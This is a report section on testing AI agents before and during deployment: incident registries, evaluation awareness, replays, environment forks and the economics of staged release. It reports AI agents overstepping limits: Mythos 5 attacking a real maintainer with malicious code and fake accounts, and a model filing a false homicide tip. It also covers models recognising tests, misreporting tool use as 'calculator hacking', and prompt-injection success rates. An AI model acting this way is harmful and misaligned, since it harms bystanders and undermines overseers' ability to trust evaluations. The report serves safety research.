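### A registry of 487 incidents

Collecting incidents from many companies avoids relying on a single deployment, but it still doesn't provide the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public records of agents that failed or had a weakness, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and the press, and merged duplicate reports.

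Each record includes how the case became public and whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. The case in which a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database counts as realized harm. A demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data does not, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the record became public | Records | Realized harm | Share |
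|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The news covers agents that delete a database but usually not those that nearly do, so the table's 95% is not how often an agent left to itself does harm. People who disclose a weakness responsibly generally do so before anyone exploits it, so we would expect a share near zero for their records. The total of 38% mostly reflects how many records came from each route.

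The measured rate of harm depends heavily on which sources supply the records. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involved realized harm. When Kumar and colleagues excluded the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%.

The way people report failures also clearly explains much of the registry's gap in harm between simple assistants and fully autonomous agents, which makes that gap weaker evidence for keeping people in charge than it first appears. Among the same 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about autonomous agents. But researchers had reported nearly all the assistant cases as weaknesses or demonstrations, whereas more than half of the autonomous cases were live attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares across the whole registry as if every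 group had the same mix of routes, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous agents, though some groups are too small for the adjustment to be precise.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could have affected which cases they collected and how they labelled them. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. Readers can check individual records against the linked sources, but the claim that existing tests have gaps calls for more caution because a security company can sell products to fill them.

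That claim rests on a comparison with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for indirect prompt injection that pairs 17 user tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. Kumar and colleagues divide agent deployments into twelve "surfaces", such as browser agents, memory stores and multi-agent systems. InjecAgent's cases cover three of them: workplace assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). Every case involves an attacker, so the benchmark doesn't test for accidents, which account for 92 of the registry's records.

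An injection benchmark needn't include accidents, and other tests do include them. τ-Bench, for instance, consists of ordinary customer requests. The comparison is a fair warning to developers who test only for attacks, but it doesn't show that there are many of them. The registry is probably most useful as a source of test ideas. The Replit case suggests giving an agent a database, telling it to change nothing, and seeing whether it obeys when something goes wrong.

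### Models that recognise a test

A second reason why laboratory results differ from pilots is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Even a test that includes the right situation can give the wrong result if this recognition changes the agent's behavior. In the vending simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5's excuse for not paying a refund was that customers were "part of the simulation anyway" and so could not be harmed.

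Such beliefs can distort a result in either direction. An agent that thinks its customers are imaginary may cheat them but not real ones, so the test makes it look worse than it is. An agent that thinks somebody is checking its honesty may behave better than usual. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, calls the belief that the surroundings are fake "simulation awareness" and distinguishes it from the suspicion that the model's conduct is being tested.

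In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of test as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

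A model that can recognise a test when asked may not mention it in its reasoning while working. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified practically every transcript from the programming benchmark SWE-Bench as a test, but its reasoning during those tasks never mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Its reasoning mentioned such a test 26.8% of the time in tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about test awareness when testing honesty than when testing programming.

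### Tests made from real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose replacing some of the invented questions with real ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Take random past conversations with an older model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and look for new kinds.
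4. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for the real ones. The method also produces a number of failures per 100,000 replies, which accounts of pilots usually lack.

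The forecasts were good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of prohibited content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The method got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The forecasts were less impressive when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall.

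The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, rather than to changes in what people asked. Testing with real questions is therefore not enough to predict failure rates if the software around the model differs from that of the live product.

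Agents make this harder because their tools can change live systems. An unreleased coding agent that repeated last month's work on one could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools, and gave it the original record of the work, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model compared the real and simulated work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids.

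OpenAI used the method again in its September 2026 safety report on GPT-6.1 Sol, this time on its own employees' coding work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. In about one case in 130, a model doing real work apparently took it for a simulation, so even a perfect simulation would not convince a model every time that it was real.

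Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for forecasts from recent private data. OpenAI says the public data do worst where use has changed most since then, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour. They are therefore least helpful for testing an agent with a payment tool.

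The method generates only one reply, so, like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, it can't account for an attacker who adapts. A sample of one million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Developers still need real use to discover what to measure. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures become apparent only across the full range of ways people use a model, and suggests using a reasoning model to look for them in users' responses. A developer who finds such a failure can then try to reproduce it.

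### Forking a radio station

Andon Labs reproduces failures with an environment fork, a copy of a real deployment that continues as a simulation. The firm used one to replay the request for the marching song:

1. **Keep the history.** The agent retains the record of what it did and read at the real station up to the request.
2. **Copy the environment.** The firm clones the station as it stood at that moment, so the agent finds the surroundings it would expect.
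3. **Simulate what follows.** From the fork onwards, the agent's actions affect only the copy, and no listener hears the song.
4. **Repeat.** The firm returns to the same moment and runs it again, with the same model or another one.

Andon Labs ran 25 trials with each of four models:

| Model | Trials in which it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
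| Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

These differences are too large to be luck. If Opus 4.8 were as likely as not to play the song, the chance of 25 refusals in a row would be about 1 in 34 million. But by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true rate of playing it could still be as high as about 11%. Getting that limit down to 1% would take about 300 trials, which is feasible in a copy but not on air.

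The fork measures what a model does after someone makes the request, but the operator also needs to know how often people make it. Suppose listeners ask for such a song four times a year. A model that agrees half the time would broadcast it about twice a year, and one at the 11% limit would do so about once every two years. The number of requests has to come from the real station's records, so the fork depends on the pilot for that number as well as for the original incident.

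In some trials, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's historical baggage and the need to be very careful, but it still played the song. A grader that gave credit for expressing concern would have passed those trials.

The other models presumably took over a history that Gemini had made, including months of its broadcasts. A station that Claude had run from the start would have had different habits and perhaps different listeners. OpenAI had a similar problem when it gave old conversations to new models, and the borrowed history caused much smaller errors than the test software did. However, OpenAI was testing single chat replies, and months of another model's broadcasts could influence an agent more.

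Petersson says that forking dramatically reduces simulation awareness, and that a model cannot detect the simulation in its first few turns. This is plausible for the first decision, because everything the agent has seen by then really happened. It becomes less plausible as simulated people start to answer. During the talk, Petersson asked a fresh copy of the San Francisco shop's agent whether it thought it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running "a very real store". One answer on stage is weak evidence, especially because a model's answers to direct questions can differ from its behaviour.

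Forks could also settle questions the pilots left open. The newsroom's second agent gave in to forged board papers, but nobody knows whether the papers alone were enough or whether earlier conversations had made it easier to persuade. With a saved copy of that shop, Andon Labs could show the papers to 25 agents with the full history and 25 with an empty one. Katherine Long's 140-message attack on the first agent would be much harder to repeat, because a person or another model would have to play Long and respond to whatever each copy of the agent said.

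### When the target was real

The UK AI Security Institute replayed a more serious incident from July 2026, when it gave models live internet access while testing whether they could break into a simulated network. It found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (quoted in Schneier, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026). Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

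Because the Institute knew how many runs it had made, it could calculate a failure rate. The failure occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that belief caused the attack, better evidence that they were real should have prevented it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by restarting the run just before the agent submitted the code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, first removing misleading words such as "persona" and then adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. The agent then continued with simulated tools, so it could not harm anyone. They repeated the test 25 times for each of nine amounts of added evidence.

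The added information did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet with only about four additions, when the researchers stopped it and asked about the attack, it said more than half the time that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. An explicit prohibition worked far better. When the researchers added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", the agent continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though even that rate is alarming given such a plain instruction.

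The 100% rate is consistent with the original 21% because the replay began when the agent was already about to attack, whereas the original count covered every run from the beginning. A replay that starts just before a failure will usually produce a higher failure rate than the deployment did, so anyone who quotes the result should also give the starting point.

Mythos 5 often used poor arguments to defend its belief that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported this belief, which would have allowed the agent to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded finishing the task even when the reasoning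 was false, but they lack the training records that could confirm this.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so this finding makes Fable 5's excuse about refunds a weaker reason to discount the vending simulation. A model whose reasoning can lead it to treat a real programmer as a persona might treat a real customer the same way. The Institute studied only cybersecurity tasks, so somebody would have to test this in a shop.

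Greater realism would have changed little for a model like Mythos 5, which attacked whether or not it had good evidence that the target was real. It may matter more for newer models. Across 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. The Institute could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at noticing the test.

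Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This makes sense because models have also said that real people were simulated. Good behaviour deserves more suspicion if the model has recognised the test, and developers need forks and replayed conversations mainly to check such results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how difficult this checking may become. It attacked in 32% of the Institute's simulated runs, and in 89% it concluded that its tools were returning fabricated results.

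## The costs and benefits of widening access in stages

Developers can use forks and replays to measure a failure without hurting anyone, but usually only after someone has run into it. In staged exposure, the developer controls how many people encounter a failure by deciding before each step whether to open the agent to a larger group. Each stage gives the developer more information, but the agent may do harm during it.

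### What a pilot costs and what it saves

We can estimate the harm from a fault by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = interactions × failure probability × loss per failure

Suppose a shop's agent wrongly pays out a $50 refund once in 2,000 interactions. A pilot of 10,000 interactions would produce about five wrong refunds and lose the shop about $250. A release with 10 million interactions would produce about 5,000 and lose it about $250,000.

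The benefit of the pilot is the later loss it prevents, which depends on whether the developer finds and fixes the fault. A pilot of this size has a 99.3% chance of including at least one wrong refund. If the developer fixes 80% of the faults it finds, the pilot saves 0.993 × 0.8 × $250,000, or about $199,000, on average.

| Interactions in the pilot | Loss during the pilot | Chance of a wrong refund | Later loss avoided |
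|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $25 | 39% | $78,700 |
| 10,000 | $250 | 99.3% | $198,700 |
| 100,000 | $2,500 | Practically 100% | $200,000 |

Expanding the pilot from 10,000 to 100,000 interactions costs another $2,250 and saves only about $1,300 more, because the smaller pilot was already almost certain to include the fault. The best size in this example is about 16,600 interactions, or smaller if each interaction also takes up staff time.

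All these figures assume that somebody notices the wrong refund. A customer who gets $50 by mistake may not mention it. If the operator notices only one failure in ten, the chance of finding the fault in 10,000 interactions drops from 99.3% to 39%, and the pilot saves $78,700 instead of $198,700. Reading the records carefully is therefore worth about $120,000 here, far more than enlarging the pilot.

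### Caps, delays, approval and repair

The failure rate can also change after the release. If someone posts a trick online that produces wrong refunds in 1% of all interactions, the operator loses $5 million over the ten million interactions. A pilot that ended before anyone thought of the trick would not have measured these losses, so the operator needs limits that work at any failure rate.

A spending cap is the simplest safeguard. Suppose the ten million interactions take a year, or about 27,400 a day, and honest customers claim $27,400 in refunds each day. The trick adds $13,700 a day. If the payment software stops automatic refunds at $30,000 a day, the total can rise by only $2,600 a day, or less than $1 million over the year. The cap blocks honest claims as well as false ones, so some honest customers will have to wait for a person to handle theirs. But the operator will also see on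 the first day that the refund budget ran out early, and will have good reason to investigate.

A cap has to cover every way the agent can give something away. The newsroom's second vending agent needed approval to spend more than $80 on an order, but nothing stopped it from setting its prices to zero.

Delays reduce the loss per failure. If the shop holds every refund for a day and catches 90% of the false ones, the average loss falls from $50 to $5, and the annual cost of the trick falls from $5 million to $500,000. This works for money because a payment is easy to hold, but the shop can't take back a home address once a stranger has read it.

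Human approval is expensive if it covers every interaction. A reviewer who earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each one costs about 17 cents per interaction, or $1.7 million for ten million, far more than the $250,000 the original fault would cost. But if only one interaction in 50 involves a refund, checking just the refunds costs about $33,000. The reviewer also needs a reason to say no, which the journalist who approved the newsroom's orders did not have.

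The speed of repair matters most once a trick is public. Without a spending limit, the shop loses $13,700 each day it takes to respond, or about $411,000 in a month. An operator can change a spending limit in minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer, so it makes sense to set the limit in advance.

### The browser agent's figures

When the browser pilot opened to 1,000 users, 11.2% of test attacks succeeded despite the new defences. To limit the damage, Anthropic blocked the agent from some kinds of site, including financial services. The company looked for testers whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

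The software developer Simon Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

The failure probability in the formula, however, is the share of interactions that contain an attack multiplied by the attack success rate. If one interaction in 10,000 contains an attack, a pilot of 100,000 interactions has ten attacks, of which about one succeeds. A release with ten million interactions has 1,000 attacks, of which 112 succeed. Attackers would probably also try more often once millions of people used the agent. Willison's objection is therefore much stronger against a general release than against a small pilot, and Anthropic wanted the attack success rate much closer to zero before releasing the agent more widely.

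Anthropic changed its tests as the agent's audience grew, so the rows are not directly comparable. The "before" and "after" figures within each row come from the same test.

| Test | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% | New defences |
| August 2025, four attack types specific to browsers | 35.7% | 0% | New defences |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.6% | 1.4% | Improved safeguards |
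| August 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% | The safeguards of November 2025 |
| August 2026, Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% | Current safeguards |

In November 2025 Anthropic opened the agent to all Max subscribers, partly because of that month's test results. The tests used an attack program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic warned that a 1% attack success rate was still a "meaningful risk".

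The Opus 4.5 results are the most useful for judging that decision. With much the same safeguards, 1.4% of attacks on the model succeeded in November, compared with 16.7% of the stronger attacks that professional red-teamers later supplied. Some of the settings and the grading also changed, but a twelvefold difference is hard to explain without the stronger attacks. The company had widened access based on a figure that applied only to the attacks it knew about.

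By the general release, the agent also resisted the stronger attacks much better. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Against Claude Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded, all in situations where Anthropic judged the possible harm to be low. Anthropic's user guide gives a rate of under 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a test that combines known techniques, apparently similar to the November test. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be above zero even when no attack succeeds in testing.

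These results all come from staged attacks. Anthropic's announcements do not report how many real attacks the pilot's users encountered or how many worked. The company trains its models on attacks that include some found by monitoring real use, so the pilot may well have helped, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from it.

### Why a company might test too little

The refund example includes everyone's losses, but a company mainly counts its own. Suppose each failure, such as booking the wrong train, costs a customer $50, and the company compensates only one affected customer in ten. The pilot would save customers and the company about $199,000 in total, but only about $20,000 of that would go to the company. If the pilot costs $50,000 to run, the company won't run it.

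Liability can fix this by making the company pay for the harm it causes, as the Air Canada ruling did for one passenger. If every customer got full compensation, the company would save $199,000 by running the pilot. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) reached a similar result with a mathematical model in which a developer chooses how novel an algorithm to build and whether to try it on a few people first. Full liability was enough to make the developer choose what was best for society.

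But a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up with $1 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $2 million or $200 million, because it goes bankrupt either way. Guerreiro and colleagues found that liability was no longer enough once they limited it. They found that requiring approval before release wasn't enough either, because developers would still build algorithms that were too risky. The best practical policy combined liability with mandatory testing for harm to others. When tests were cheap, this came close to the ideal result without requiring a regulator's approval.

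Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) changed their conclusion in a later version of the paper, which has the same title but allows for developers being more optimistic about risk than the rest of society. Optimism weakens the effect of liability even on a company that can pay. In the train example, a company that believes the fault occurs once in 20,000 interactions, rather than once in 2,000, expects the pilot to save less than $8,000, so it won't spend $50,000 on it even if it expects to pay for every wrong ticket.

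The new model works in two periods:

1. The developer releases the algorithm to μ people. The chance that this reveals how harmful it is equals (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of people needed to be certain and α is less than 1. With κ = 10,000 and α = 0.5, for example, 100 people give a 10% chance and 2,500 give a 50% chance.
2. Everyone sees the results, and the developer releases the algorithm to the whole population or withdraws it.

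Let u be a user's gain from the algorithm, net of any expected harm to that user, and let h be the harm that each user is expected to do to each of the N households in the population. A developer that suffers as much as one household will release the algorithm to everyone at once whenever h is less than u. The release is worthwhile for society only if (N + 1) × h is less than u. With millions of households, the developer will accept a far greater risk than society would.

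A tax on expected harm could close this gap, but the regulator would have to know what each developer believed, and developers would pay less if they pretended to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator require a limited test when uncertainty is high, then approve the release or order a withdrawal. The regulator would also cap the test's size, because an optimistic developer would include too many people. When uncertainty is low, the developer could release the algorithm without a test.

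If the developer could not withdraw the algorithm after the first period, the regulator would have to allow or forbid the release at the start, before seeing any results. A real pilot can also become hard to withdraw if customers come to depend on the agent, or if the company has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

The theory supports staged exposure, but it relies on convenient assumptions. In the model, everyone sees the test results, whereas a real developer holds the records and decides what to publish. The model also has only one developer, so no rival gains customers during the test. And it measures success by the regulator's view of the risk, which could be wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risks.

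Some developers already limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The developers still decide when the results are good enough, whereas under the theory a regulator would decide.

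### People who never agreed to take part

The expected-loss formula does not account for who bears the loss. Five strangers who each lose $50 in a pilot may spare thousands of others the same loss, but they were not asked and get nothing in return.

Even an internal evaluation can affect strangers if the agent has access to the internet. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled out a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In a separate incident, a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway.

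The false tip did little damage because a filter treated it as spam before detectives saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). But Anthropic did not tell the police until 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026).

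In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). It also planned to improve its monitoring and to report on its models' behaviour more often, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

Anthropic had already added one safeguard after the summer's cybersecurity incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the false tip, because the model involved was supposed to be using live web pages.

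Tests on copied websites are less realistic, so the suspension means some failures on live sites will first appear when a customer is using the agent. The suspension was still reasonable, because a copy of the police page with a working form would have been enough to find out whether the model would send a false tip. A test that puts strangers at risk is much easier to defend when testing on a copy couldn't provide the same information.

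Defenders of pilots can reply that a general release also exposes people who never agreed to it, and many more of them. That is a good argument for holding a pilot before a release, but it doesn't settle what the developer owes the people affected. The developer can repay lost money, which would cost $250 in the refund example, but it can't repay a family for a false lead in a murder case. Pilots should therefore start with actions whose effects the developer can undo or pay for, and a person should approve messages to people who haven't agreed to take part.

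### Rare and severe harm

Small pilots are unlikely to reveal rare failures, even very expensive ones. Suppose an agent leaks a customer's medical file once in a million interactions, and each leak does $1 million of harm. A release with ten million interactions would cause about ten leaks and $10 million of harm. A pilot of 10,000 interactions has only a 1% chance of including a leak. The pilot would cause $10,000 of harm on average and prevent about $80,000, so it is still worth running, but more than 99% of the expected harm would remain.

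Widening access in several steps works better. A later stage of a million interactions has a 63% chance of including at least one leak. That stage would do $1 million of harm on average, but a developer who found the fault then could still prevent most of the harm from the full release. This only makes sense if one leak is tolerable, so tests for catastrophic failures still have to stay in the laboratory.

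Proving that a failure is rare takes even more trials than finding it. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) measures the reliability of self-driving cars against a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a car was at least that safe, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. This is the rule of three again, applied to miles instead of interactions.

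Kalra and Paddock found that some questions about the safety of self-driving cars would take hundreds of billions of miles of driving to answer. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and called for new testing methods and for regulations that can adapt as evidence comes in.

Similarly, an agent's developer would need about three million interactions without the medical leak to show that it happens less than once in a million. If the developer then replaced the model, that record might no longer apply, and it would have to start counting again. Agents can accumulate interactions much faster than cars accumulate miles, but developers replace their models every few months.

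A pilot with no failures can't prove that an agent is safe, but it can still be worth running a pilot because a single wrong refund in 10,000 interactions is enough to reveal a fault.

### When a good result leads to a bad release

A pilot can also make a developer too confident. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has a certain fault. If the fault would cause a failure once in 2,000 interactions, then 10,000 interactions without a failure reduce that chance to 0.7%. If it would cause a failure once in a million, the chance only falls to 49.75%. A manager who sees "no incidents in 10,000 interactions" may conclude that both kinds of fault are unlikely.

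The restrictions that make a pilot safe also reduce what it can show. Anthropic's first browser pilot couldn't reveal much about how the agent would handle a bank's website, because the company had blocked such sites. A pilot in which users confirm every purchase is weak evidence about an agent that buys things without asking. Removing a restriction because the pilot went well changes the conditions that produced the good result, so the developer should treat the change as a new stage with its own small group of users and spending cap.

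Developers can partly protect themselves by deciding in advance which results would stop a release. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a score that combines an agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and data, its compliance with the rules, and the operator's ability to monitor it and reverse a release. Certain failures or missing evidence block the release however high the other scores are. Bousetouane is affiliated with a company that makes software for such tests, but a developer can adopt the rule without the product. In the refund example, the developer could decide before the pilot that any unexplained payment over $500 stops the release until somebody finds the cause. After the pilot, with a launch date announced and customers waiting, it would be much easier to dismiss the same payment as a one-off.
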